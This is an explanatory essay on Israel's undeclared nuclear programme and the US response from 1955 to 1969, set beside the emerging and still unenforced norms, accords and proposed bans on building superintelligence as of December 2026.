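# Israel's Nuclear Opacity and Undeclared Superintelligence Programs

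## What is nuclear opacity, and is there yet a norm against building superintelligence?

Most governments and specialists believe that Israel has had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s. No Israeli government has ever confirmed it, and the United States, Israel's closest ally, will not officially do so either. Avner Cohen, the Israeli-American historian who wrote the standard books on the subject, counts Israel as the sixth country to acquire the bomb. The first five (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) worked in secret, tested a device and then made it public. India and Pakistan later did much the same. Cohen explained in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Avner Cohen’s Interview* (2018) that Israel has never declared an arsenal or carried out a test that other countries recognised as one. Some still suspect that an event near South Africa in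 September 1979 was an Israeli test.

Israeli officials repeatedly say that Israel will not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Arms Control Wonk's *Israel's bomb*, a collection of posts by nonproliferation specialists, discusses this pledge alongside the "No First Use" policies of India and China. Unlike a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, Israel's pledge does not concede that the country has them, and it leaves open what would count as "introducing" them.

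The Hebrew name for the policy is *amimut*, usually translated as opacity. In an essay for the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, Cohen describes it as a mixture of secrecy, ambiguity and taboo. The secrecy is ordinary, in that Israel's atomic energy commission keeps its archives sealed. The ambiguity lies in the pledge. The taboo affects public speech, since Israelis who write about the arsenal must, at least technically, attribute what they say to foreign sources. Cohen also regards opacity as a joint policy, with the United States in a "guardian role". American officials do not declassify documents that would affirm, as a fact known to them, that Israel is a nuclear weapons state, though he notes one significant exception, a 1974 intelligence estimate. The American role dates from a 1969 understanding under President Nixon,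 without which, Cohen thinks, Israel could not have kept up its stance.

### Opacity, secrecy, bluff and latency

Opacity is a policy of neither confirming nor denying a capability that others widely believe exists. Secrecy means keeping others from knowing a fact. People confuse the two because a weapons program usually starts in secrecy, but opacity can continue after secrecy has failed, as it has in Israel. Acknowledgement is an official statement, by the possessor or by another government, that the capability exists. A newspaper investigation or a satellite photograph can end secrecy without any government acknowledging the capability.

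| Situation | Does the state have the weapon? | What do others believe? | What does the state say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Yes | They do not know | Nothing, or a denial |
| Opacity | Yes | That it has the weapon | It neither confirms nor denies |
| Bluff | No | That it has, or may have, the weapon | It hints or boasts |
| Latency | No, but it could build one | That it could build one | Usually that its program is civil |
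| Declared possession | Yes | That it has the weapon | It confirms |

The evidence that Israel has nuclear weapons is strong enough to set aside the possibility that it is bluffing, though opacity and a bluff can look alike from outside because a government may hint and refuse to elaborate in either case. Besides the 1974 estimate, Cohen conducted more than 150 interviews for his 1998 book *Israel and the Bomb*, and he describes a significant arsenal with a command-and-control system behind it. Israel's policy has also continued for decades after outsiders learned the truth, which would have ended a bluff.

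Latency is harder to distinguish from opacity. The term covers countries that have the materials and skills to make a bomb but have not made one. Japan, with its large civil nuclear industry and stock of plutonium, is the usual example. Cohen believes that on the eve of the June 1967 war Israel had a rudimentary explosive device that it could have set off as a demonstration but could not have mounted on a missile or an aircraft. He also says that some weapons in Israel's present arsenal may not be quite fully assembled, and are perhaps hours from completion. Whether a country in that position has the bomb depends partly on the definition, and the non-introduction pledge leaves Israel free to choose the definition that suits it.

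### The treaty and the wider norm

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its members into two classes. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection of its civil nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons. All members commit to negotiating towards disarmament, and all keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Nearly every state has joined the treaty, but Israel, India and Pakistan never have.

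The NPT binds only its parties, and Israel never signed it, so Israel's arsenal does not violate the treaty. It does go against the nonproliferation norm, the shared expectation that no further states will acquire nuclear weapons. This norm is broader and less precise than the treaty. When other governments enforce it, they use criticism, pressure and sanctions, which they can direct even at countries that never signed the treaty. Cohen writes that one purpose of opacity was to avoid such pressure. Another was to keep a regional nuclear monopoly without provoking an arms race with neighbours such as Egypt and Iraq.

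Israel had no recognised nuclear explosion before the treaty's cut-off date of January 1967, so declaring its weapons today would not make it a sixth lawful nuclear power. It could join the treaty only as a country without nuclear weapons, after giving up its own. Israel therefore has almost nothing to gain legally from a declaration.

### Superintelligence, and what counts as a bid for it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Other definitions differ only slightly in wording. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

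Neither wording gives an inspector anything to measure. A nuclear explosion is an event with a date and a yield, so the drafters of the NPT could base their legal categories on it. No such event marks the arrival of superintelligence. A developer and its critics could argue for a long time over whether a system was "vastly" or only considerably better than people, and over which tasks to count. An owner that wanted to keep its system's status unclear would therefore have more room to do so than Israel has ever had, because it could dispute the label without denying any particular fact.

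A superintelligence bid is a deliberate effort by a government or a company to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues use the word "bid" more narrowly, for a state's attempt at unilateral dominance through AI, and they expect rival states to respond with sabotage, from cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on datacentres. The threat of sabotage could restrain governments even if they share no norm against building superintelligence. But the narrower definition leaves out companies, which have so far made the most visible bids. The same paper describes several "AI Manhattan Projects" as already under way in 2025, with money from some of the world's most powerful corporations.

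These projects differ from Israel's in that their ambition is public. The Future of Life Institute observes that many leading companies openly say they want to build superintelligence within the coming decade. An undeclared program is one whose existence, purpose or level of capability its owner does not officially admit, so a company can be open about its purpose and still have an undeclared program if it keeps its level of capability secret. At present no one has much reason to conceal the purpose, whereas Israel stayed silent in the face of a norm that made disclosure damaging.

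The US government has made the term less clear. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). For now the two expressions mean the same thing in law, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order also required a presidential adviser to propose a new statutory definition by late November 2026, though only Congress could enact it. An American document with "Super Intelligence" in its title may therefore have nothing to do with machines that surpass people.

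### What exists by way of a norm

The Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, is the clearest call for a prohibition. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. It has more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) highlighted Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. A Future of Life Institute newsletter also lists researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and seven former members of the US Congress. The coalition is unusually broad, but its members signed as individuals, and no government has taken on any obligation under the statement.

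"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, asked for much less. More than 1,200 people at the leading AI companies signed it, including senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They argued that society may need the option to buy time, because the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. But competition, they said, discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone down together do not exist. Their one request, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated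 research* points out that the text does not call for a stop or even a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which supports developing the ability to slow down but makes no commitment about when to use it.

Trump then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on the same day as his order on vocabulary, together with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. In the one-page accord, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of all this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of the terms as "police yourselves". Nobody can enforce the accord in court, as the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’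 accord* explains, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the ceremony without signing.

None of the four undertakings limits what a company may build. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump described the technology that day as a contest with a winner and a loser and probably no second place. The best reason to take the Accord seriously is that it might gain legal force. Its text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Arnold & Porter advise that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If that happened, the result would be a standard of care that developers of powerful AI could meet in full while still building superintelligence.

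The next text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), has governments among its signatories. Leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it on 9 November 2026, at President Macron's initiative, along with the heads of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China is on the list of signatories in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026).

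The Paris commitments are more detailed than the White House ones. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promise to inform the public about their systems' capabilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, and to build in ways of shutting them off. Governments plan confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of reprisal. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the presidency's announcement set out no timetable and no sanctions, and Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported the next day that the French safety group CeSIA had criticized the text for lacking means of enforcement. The text's opening sentence, which also opens Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety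 and security* (2026), affirms a shared interest in "building advanced artificial intelligence", so it would be odd to read it as the start of a prohibition.

Later that month, the United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states there to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* adds that he wants the framework in place by next year, with independent oversight. Macron told the same summit that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, and he argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a market. His suggestion is the closest any leader at these meetings came to proposing a penalty.

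Some legislators want to ban superintelligence outright. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in September on bills to do so in the United States and Britain. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pass a ban, in a statement carried by Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She was responding to a public warning that superintelligence "is arriving" from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Researchers have also drafted an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, but it remains a proposal.

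As of December 2026, no international rule bars states from trying to build superintelligence, and the expectation that they should refrain exists mainly among campaigners, some legislators and part of the public. A government that started an undeclared program would breach nothing comparable to the NPT, or even to the looser norm that Israel has had to work around. Any comparison with Israel therefore has to use a norm that people have proposed but states have not yet accepted.

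What counts as a violation would depend on the form of the norm. Under a prohibition like the one in the October 2025 Statement, building superintelligence would be the violation, and silence would be a way to avoid the consequences. Under commitments like those made in Paris, a developer would be in violation if it hid what its systems could do, whatever it had built. Could an undeclared program escape such a norm, either because other governments failed to detect it or because those that did chose to say nothing? If so, would the opacity weaken the norm, or would it help preserve it by avoiding an open violation?

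## How did Israel build a nuclear capability without declaring it?

David Ben-Gurion returned to power in 1955 as Israel's prime minister and defence minister, and soon ordered a secret study of whether Israel could build what it needed to make nuclear explosives. He gave the job to Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the defence ministry. Peres wanted a foreign supplier who would sell Israel the most complete package available, so that Israel would not have to develop the technology from scratch. He had found one by 1958, according to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015), which draws on declassified American records.

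Israel first turned to the United States, asking in 1956 for help with a 10-megawatt reactor. American officials answered that a reactor able to produce plutonium would come with strict safeguards, meaning inspections to check that nothing went into weapons, and Israel dropped the request. It later accepted a much smaller American research reactor at Soreq, which Cohen and Burr think also served as camouflage for the real project.

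France was more willing. In September 1956 the two countries' atomic energy commissions agreed in principle on a small research reactor. Weeks later Israel, France and Britain attacked Egypt in the Suez campaign, and the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against all three. The crisis left France more determined to get its own bomb, and it agreed to help Israel get one too. In October 1957 Peres signed an agreement for a far larger reactor, comparable to the one that made plutonium for France at Marcoule. Construction began in 1958 near Dimona, in the Negev desert.

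A reactor of this kind turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium as it runs. To make the plutonium usable in a bomb, a chemical plant must dissolve the spent fuel and extract the plutonium, a step known as reprocessing. Reactors have many peaceful uses, but a small country without nuclear power stations has little civilian reason to own a reprocessing plant. Israel built one underground, six storeys deep. Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* describes Dimona as "a secret within a secret", with the French agreement as the outer secret and the reprocessing plant as the inner one.

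The reactor also needed heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium, without enrichment. Norway sold Israel 20 tons in February 1959 on condition that Israel use it peacefully and allow inspection. The heavy water was shipped from British surplus, and some British officials wanted to tell the United States, but Britain apparently never did.

Cohen and Burr think Israel was hiding the project mainly from the United States, because the Americans opposed the spread of nuclear weapons and could pressure France. If the Americans had found out two years earlier, or perhaps even one, the project might not have survived.

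### The textile factory

American officials did have clues. In April 1958 the chairman of Israel's atomic energy commission, Ernst David Bergmann, told an American diplomat that Israel was planning an "experimental" reactor, and American analysts assumed he meant Soreq. In June 1959 Norwegian officials told an American counterpart about the heavy water. The memorandum of that conversation got lost among middle-ranking officials, and no senior official read it until December 1960.

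The first explicit report came in late July 1960. An employee of the American company installing the Soreq reactor told the US embassy in Tel Aviv that the French were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba, the nearest large town to Dimona. He had heard this from an Israeli oil executive.

In September 1960 Addy Cohen, a senior official in Israel's Treasury, was showing Ambassador Ogden Reid and some of his staff the Negev from a helicopter when one of the Americans asked about a big construction site. "Why, that's a textile plant," Cohen replied. Three months later, after the truth had come out, he told American diplomats that "that was our story at the time". But in 2015, aged 87, he told the historians that he had made it up on the spot, thinking of a real textile plant at Dimona.

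His later version is more believable than it sounds, because other Israeli officials gave the Americans different answers, and an agreed cover story would presumably have been more consistent. Officials variously described the site as a metallurgical research centre, a weather station and part of a new university. One said it was a military installation and suggested asking the military attaché.

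In October the State Department sent its embassies a list of technical questions from the CIA, marked as routine. An American atomic energy representative in Paris asked a member of the French commission about the matter, and he flatly denied that France was helping Israel build a nuclear power reactor. The denial was technically true because Dimona was not meant to generate electricity.

Better information came from Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan who had visited Israel as a guest of its atomic energy commission. His hosts had told him the site was an agricultural experiment station. Gomberg noticed that Israel was training far more nuclear specialists than its declared projects needed. At the Weizmann Institute, someone dismayed his guide by mentioning plans to work with gram quantities of plutonium. Gomberg reported his conclusions to officials in Washington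 on 1 December. By then, American attachés had also photographed the reactor's dome.

On 8 December the US intelligence agencies agreed that "plutonium production for weapons is at least one major purpose of this effort". The next day Secretary of State Christian Herter showed the photographs to the Israeli ambassador, Avraham Harman, who said he knew nothing about the project. A week later France's foreign minister told Herter that the reactor was a copy of the one at Marcoule and that France would take back any plutonium. When Herter asked who was paying, the minister said he assumed the money came from the United States.

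American newspapers had already reported the story when Harman replied on 20 December. He said Israel was building a 24-megawatt research reactor that had nothing to do with weapons. The next day Ben-Gurion told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that the reactor was "exclusively for peaceful purposes".

American officials doubted Israel's figure of 24 megawatts as well as the reactor's stated purpose. Herter had told a French diplomat that the reactor was at least ten times as large as Israel claimed, and Gomberg put it at about 250 megawatts of heat. The size mattered because a reactor's plutonium output rises with its power. But even Israel's figure should have worried them. By the usual rule of thumb, a reactor of this type makes about a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. Running 300 days a year at 24 megawatts, it would make roughly 7 kilograms a year, a little more than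 the Nagasaki bomb contained.

In January 1961, a post-mortem by the US intelligence agencies concluded that they could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year earlier if they had shared and read their own reports properly. Some former officials told Avner Cohen that colleagues sympathetic to Israel had held information back. A CIA photographic analyst recalled that President Eisenhower saw spy-plane pictures of the site in 1958 and did not react. The post-mortem cannot settle why the agencies took so long, because its drafters were deliberately vague about secret sources and never mentioned the spy planes.

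The State Department publicly welcomed Israel's assurances but complained privately to its embassy of Israel's "clearly apparent lack of candor". Eisenhower had only weeks left in office and did not want a confrontation. He wanted Israel to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the new international body set up to check that nuclear material was used peacefully. In January 1961, Ben-Gurion refused to accept it "until all reactors are treated as equals". He said that Israel had no plans to produce nuclear weapons, and that scientists from friendly countries could visit, provided that nothing leaked.

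### Guests at Dimona

American scientists first saw the reactor in May 1961 and found nothing that contradicted Israel's account. The next visit, in September 1962, lasted about forty minutes. In 1963, President Kennedy pressed Israel hard to allow thorough visits twice a year. Israel agreed to regular visits, but the Americans came only about once a year, usually for a single day.

Each visit required Israel's consent, which was not automatic. When American officials raised the subject in February 1966, Israel's foreign minister promised to help with "lobbying" for a visit once he got home, according to the record in Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Warned of Disastrous Impact of Going Nuclear*. Israel also wanted the visits kept secret. The Americans objected that private assurances were of limited value because they wanted something that would reassure the public.

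The two governments did not even agree on what to call the arrangement. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador in Washington and later its prime minister, explained in November 1968 that his government had carefully avoided the word "inspect". "The word 'visit' means you are a guest in our country—not an inspector," he said, according to *309. Memorandum of Conversation*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

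The Israelis did not show their American visitors the reprocessing plant. By later accounts, workers walled off the elevator that led down to it before the Americans arrived. The visitors could examine the reactor but had no way of knowing what happened to its fuel.

*1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) presents a December 1960 report in which American analysts stated unequivocally that Dimona would include a reprocessing plant and was related to weapons. In every later American intelligence report known to Burr and Cohen, until the late 1960s, analysts treated reprocessing as an open question. The American visits to Dimona probably contributed to this uncertainty, because a team that tours a site and sees no plant returns with apparent evidence that there is none. The Americans' confidence in their visits made it harder to recover what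 analysts had correctly concluded before the visits began.

Some US officials remained optimistic into 1967. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) dates Israel reaching the nuclear threshold to late 1966. In March 1967 the US ambassador in Tel Aviv, Walworth Barbour, wrote that he was glad colleagues were treating "alarming reports" about Israel's nuclear work with caution, and that Dimona did not seem to be running "at full blast" (his letter is in a footnote to Jewish Virtual Library's *Rusk Concerned About Israel's Nuclear Capability*). Israel assembled its first devices about two months later, just before the June war.

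Israel's concealment was still working on the State Department in January 1968, when the department told President Johnson that it was "reasonably, though not entirely, confident" that Israel had not started a weapons program. It based this on what it called "our irregular visits". Some people in the CIA had believed since 1966 that Israel had a full nuclear weapons capability, but according to the National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT*, the CIA did not share this with the State Department.

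The last team went to Dimona in July 1969. (The summary in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) gives the year as 1961, but the cable and memorandum it describes are from July and August 1969.) The Israelis restricted the visit so tightly that the team could not make a full examination, and Barbour unsuccessfully asked Prime Minister Golda Meir for another visit. The team's members from the US Atomic Energy Commission partly blamed Washington, which they believed would not support "a real 'inspection' effort" in which they could "feel authorized to ask directly pertinent questions".

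This complaint came from people with a frustrating job, but other American conduct supports it. When Rabin objected to the word "inspect" in 1968, the American negotiator immediately offered to replace it with "visit". A real inspection would have required a government willing to confront Israel when it refused access, and to act on whatever the inspectors found. The White House ended the visits altogether after President Nixon reached an understanding with Meir in September 1969.

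### Two meanings of "introduce"

While the visits went on, Israel also put its non-introduction pledge in writing in a 1965 memorandum of understanding with the United States, but for three years nobody made Israel define "introduce".

Johnson's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, tried to get a clearer answer in 1966. He told Israeli diplomats that the nuclear card was either in their deck or not, and that they should forget about American support if they were keeping the option open, according to a telegram in the Jewish Virtual Library. The Americans gained more leverage in 1968, when the NPT opened for signature and Israel asked to buy 50 F-4 Phantoms, among the most advanced combat aircraft of the time.

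Israel's deputy prime minister, Yigal Allon, met Rusk that September. He said Israel had no nuclear weapons and repeated the pledge, as if the two meant the same thing. He added that he personally expected Israel to sign the NPT "sooner or later".

Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, ran the negotiations over the aircraft. In a memo beforehand, he had listed what he wanted in return, including inspections of specified sites every six months, a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons without American knowledge or consent, and Israel's signature on the NPT. He handed Rabin a draft agreement along these lines on 5 November. Rabin asked whether it was the official position that Israel would get no Phantoms without these conditions. "That would be my recommendation," Warnke replied, according to the minutes in Office of the Historian's *308. Memorandum of Conversation*. Three days later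 Rabin replied for his government that Israel had come to buy 50 Phantoms and would not "mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel" to get them.

Israeli representatives then appealed to the White House, which had Warnke drop the draft. At the next session, on 12 November, he asked what the pledge meant. Rabin said that a country had to test a weapon before it could deploy it, and that a country with an untested device had therefore not introduced nuclear weapons. Warnke pointed out that the United States had dropped an untested type of bomb on Hiroshima. In his view, a country introduced nuclear weapons as soon as it had all the physical components of one.

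Two accounts differ on where Rabin drew the line. In *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969 that Israeli Nuclear Program is* (Burr and Cohen, 2014), he says, as his personal view, that either a test or an official public acknowledgement would cross it. In Burr and Cohen's 2006 article, crossing it takes both a test and a public declaration, which would have left Israel free to test in secret. The table uses the stricter 2014 version.

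| What Israel might do | Rabin's reading | Warnke's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Run the reactor and separate plutonium | Permitted | Permitted, if it stops short of weapon components |
| Hold all the parts of a bomb, unassembled | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Keep a finished bomb that it has never tested | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Test a bomb | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Announce that it has the bomb | Forbidden | Forbidden |

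Under Rabin's reading of the pledge, Israel could build an arsenal of any size as long as it didn't set off a bomb or admit to having one. Warnke read the pledge as a promise not to have the bomb, which Israel had probably already broken. Years later he told one of the historians that Rabin's definition had made him realise, as he listened, that Israel had the bomb. The CIA had told Johnson that summer, but apparently neither Warnke nor Rusk knew.

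Johnson told Warnke to stop pressing for an agreed definition. The two sides gave up on a joint document and exchanged letters, so that neither had to endorse the other's terms. Rabin's letter of 22 November repeated the pledge and promised that Israel would not use American aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Warnke's reply, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Israelis Request Phantoms, U.S. Wants Conditions*, accepted those assurances but stated the American position that "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" would count as introduction. This was slightly looser than what he had argued in the talks, since Israel could have claimed that unassembled parts were not yet a nuclear arm.

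The American reading still had some force on paper, because the United States could cancel the sale before delivery in "unusual and compelling circumstances", and Warnke wrote that a breach of Israel's assurances would qualify. But Rabin telephoned him, worried that the letter might suggest that Israel had accepted the American definition. Warnke agreed to change its last sentence, and the sale closed without the two sides agreeing on a definition. In a July 1969 memo quoted by Ynetnews, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that the Israelis plainly took the pledge to mean that they could possess nuclear weapons.

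By then the site at Dimona had been public knowledge for more than eight years. Newspapers had written about it, Ben-Gurion had described it to parliament, and American scientists had toured it. Israel had hidden the reactor's purpose, the plant beneath it, and the assembly of the first devices. American officials helped keep these secret. Burr and Cohen report that on 5 November 1968, Warnke told Rabin that some of what Washington had learned about Israel's nuclear work had shocked American officials. Rabin asked what he meant, and the US government still keeps Warnke's answer classified.

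## Why did the United States accept an undeclared Israeli bomb in 1969?

Paul Warnke stayed on at the Pentagon for a while after Richard Nixon became president in January 1969. On 15 February he wrote to the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, that after his talks with Rabin he thought Israel either had nuclear weapons or was very close to having them. He urged "another serious, concerted, and sustained effort" to stop Israel's work on the weapons and on missiles to carry them, beginning with an approach from the president. He expected the Israelis to resist hard.

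Laird agreed. According to Burr and Cohen, he wrote to Secretary of State William Rogers, Henry Kissinger and the CIA director, Richard Helms, in February and again in March. He wanted a meeting outside the usual National Security Council (NSC) channels because the matter was so delicate. By March he was also citing intelligence that Israel was trying to buy fast computers for weapons work. Rogers doubted that one more computer would make much difference and suggested sending the question to a committee.

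Nixon had already weakened Laird's case. On 5 February, according to the National Security Archive, he committed the United States to ratifying the NPT but forbade any plan to press other countries to sign it. Morton Halperin, who worked for Kissinger, recalls that he and a colleague lobbied Kissinger for the treaty. Kissinger told them that any country with major security problems would try to get the bomb, and that the United States should not interfere.

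On 11 April Kissinger ordered a formal study of Israel's nuclear weapons program, National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40). Burr and Cohen think he was responding to Laird and wanted the White House to control the discussion. He limited the study to a few people from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and his own staff. He left out the government's arms control agency and the Atomic Energy Commission, even though the commission ran the visits to Dimona.

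From the start, Kissinger asked for the study to give options for three situations: things stayed as they were, Israel completed a device that the Americans knew about but the Arabs did not, or both the Americans and the Arabs knew that Israel was ready to deploy.

### Persuade first, or press at once

The departments replied on 30 May. Their study is now public in the same declassified file as Richardson (1969), *Israel's Nuclear Program*, a later memorandum to Nixon from Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson. The drafters assumed that Israel had not yet equipped its forces with nuclear weapons but would do so within 18 months. They agreed that deployment would harm American interests enough to justify "a major US effort" to prevent it.

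They thought the Arab states would need at least ten years to build a bomb, even with a lot of outside help. They also thought Moscow would probably offer the Arabs vague assurances and more conventional arms rather than nuclear weapons, and perhaps threaten to aim some of its own missiles at Israel. But each superpower would then have to protect its clients more closely, and a local war could more easily become a confrontation between the two superpowers. The Arab states would also refuse to ratify the NPT, and India, Japan and perhaps Australia would have a new argument for staying out.

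The drafters also accepted that nobody could take away Israel's knowledge of how to build a bomb. They wanted Israel to sign the NPT and stop short of finished weapons. The State Department was willing to interpret the treaty loosely enough that Israel could sign and still keep the ability to make weapons at short notice.

The two departments disagreed about how to get even this much. The State Department thought threatening to cut off conventional arms had a "built-in contradiction", because an Israel short of aircraft and tanks would have more reason to finish its nuclear weapons. A cut-off would also be hard to defend in public while Arab raids on Israel continued, and the Israelis, knowing this, would doubt the threat. The United States was also discussing an Arab-Israeli settlement with the Soviet Union, for which it might need the same leverage. The department therefore wanted to begin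 with persuasion, leave any sanctions implicit, and review the position before September, when the first Phantoms were due.

Its own officials had little confidence that this would succeed. In the section of the study on their preferred course, they conceded that persuasion alone had already failed and that there was "no reason to believe it will be more effective in the future". Joseph Sisco, the assistant secretary for the region, had written in April that only a fundamental threat to the relationship might move Israel, and that such a threat would cause a political uproar at home. He expected half-measures with arms deliveries to fail.

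The Pentagon answered that the contradiction was "more apparent than real". Israel was so much stronger than its neighbours that it would stay ahead for at least a year without new American equipment, so the United States could withhold aircraft without endangering Israel. Israel's generals would not want to trade a reliable supply of conventional weapons for nuclear missiles, and Israel could not count on its usual support in America if the quarrel was about the bomb. The Pentagon put the chance of getting the assurances without a public confrontation at about 75 percent.

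The Pentagon wanted to act quickly, before the program became publicly known, and to demand more than the State Department thought realistic. Israel would have to sign the NPT, promise privately to stop its weapons work, and accept inspections to verify that it had stopped. It would also have to give up the Jericho, a missile with a range of about 300 miles. The Pentagon reasoned that the Jericho made little military sense with a conventional warhead, so everyone would assume it carried a nuclear one. State Department officials thought that adding missiles to the demands would be "overloading the circuit".

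The drafters did not explain where the 75 percent came from, and the latest evidence suggested that pressure might fail. In November 1968 Rabin had rejected similar conditions on the same aircraft, and Israeli representatives had then got the White House to drop them. The Pentagon's analysis held that a confrontation was likely only if Israel thought the Americans were bluffing or believed it could get them to back down. After 1968 Israel had reason to believe both. But Johnson had withdrawn the pressure before anyone could find out whether it would work, so the episode is better evidence of American resolve than of Israel's.

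The study's drafters assumed, wrongly as it turned out, that Israel would want its nuclear force to be publicly known. Rabin had told Warnke that nuclear weapons deter only if there is "public acknowledgment" of them. If the drafters had been right, American silence could only have postponed the damage. But they also noticed that Israel still denied having the bomb, and that its program had so far had little effect on how countries outside the region viewed the NPT.

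### Packard's objection and Kissinger's answer

The officials' positions had moved closer together by 26 June, when a review group met under Kissinger. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, said that if Israel signed the NPT and promised not to deploy nuclear weapons, "we could live with a secret research and development program", and nobody objected. The CIA's representative said that Israel already had 11 missiles and would have 25 to 30 by the end of 1970, ten of them reportedly with nuclear warheads. Richardson was ready to tell the Israelis, if a first approach failed, that the United States might have to reconsider supplying the Phantoms, but Kissinger wanted to avoid a direct confrontation.

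On 14 July Packard wrote to Laird that a failure to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel", and would leave "matters dangerous to our security in their hands". He had just said that he could tolerate secret research, but he would not accept secrecy without binding promises. Without them, the United States would be delivering strike aircraft to a country that it believed was building nuclear weapons, while keeping quiet about those weapons. Israel alone would decide whether to finish, reveal or use them, but the United States would share the consequences. The study had already warned that many Arabs would hold Washington responsible for "allowing" an Israeli bomb, and that a war could draw in both superpowers.

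Five days later, Kissinger argued for a more modest aim. He told Nixon that ideally Israel would have no nuclear weapons, but that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". According to The Washington Times (2009), he reasoned that if Israel announced its arsenal or tested a bomb, the Soviet Union might offer the Arab states a nuclear guarantee. If the weapons stayed secret, the Soviets might "have an incentive not to know", in a phrase reported by Fox News, because they might not want to pay for an Arab effort to match Israel.

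In *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (1969), Kissinger wrote that the United States could not control Israel's program and "may not want to try to". Israel might already have the bomb, so the Americans might only be able to persuade the Israelis "to keep what they have secret". He believed this would be enough, because the program would have international effects only once it became public knowledge.

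Kissinger also saw a problem with withholding the Phantoms that neither department had discussed much. He thought Israel would not take the Americans seriously unless they were prepared to withhold something it badly needed. But if they withheld the aircraft, they would have to explain why, and the explanation would reveal the Israeli bomb. Ynetnews' *Kissinger in 1969* quotes the passage at length. This objection is stronger than the State Department's, since it would apply however well armed Israel was. It is weaker if the threat was made privately and Israel also wanted to keep it private, as the Pentagon was betting it would.

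Kissinger knew what Packard's side would say. On the same page, he listed two arguments against telling Israel that secrecy was the American objective. First, the United States would have "an indefensible record", because it would be ignoring the bomb and delivering the Phantoms anyway. Second, Israel could let the world know "indirectly but unmistakably" what it had without breaking any promise. He then stated his conclusion without rebutting either argument.

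Kissinger also warned Nixon in the memorandum that the Israelis, whose survival was threatened, were probably more likely than almost anyone else to use nuclear weapons, The Jerusalem Post reported. Secrecy could limit the Arab and Soviet reactions, the dangers to which Kissinger gave most weight, but it would not make Israel less likely to use the weapons or make them less destructive in a war.

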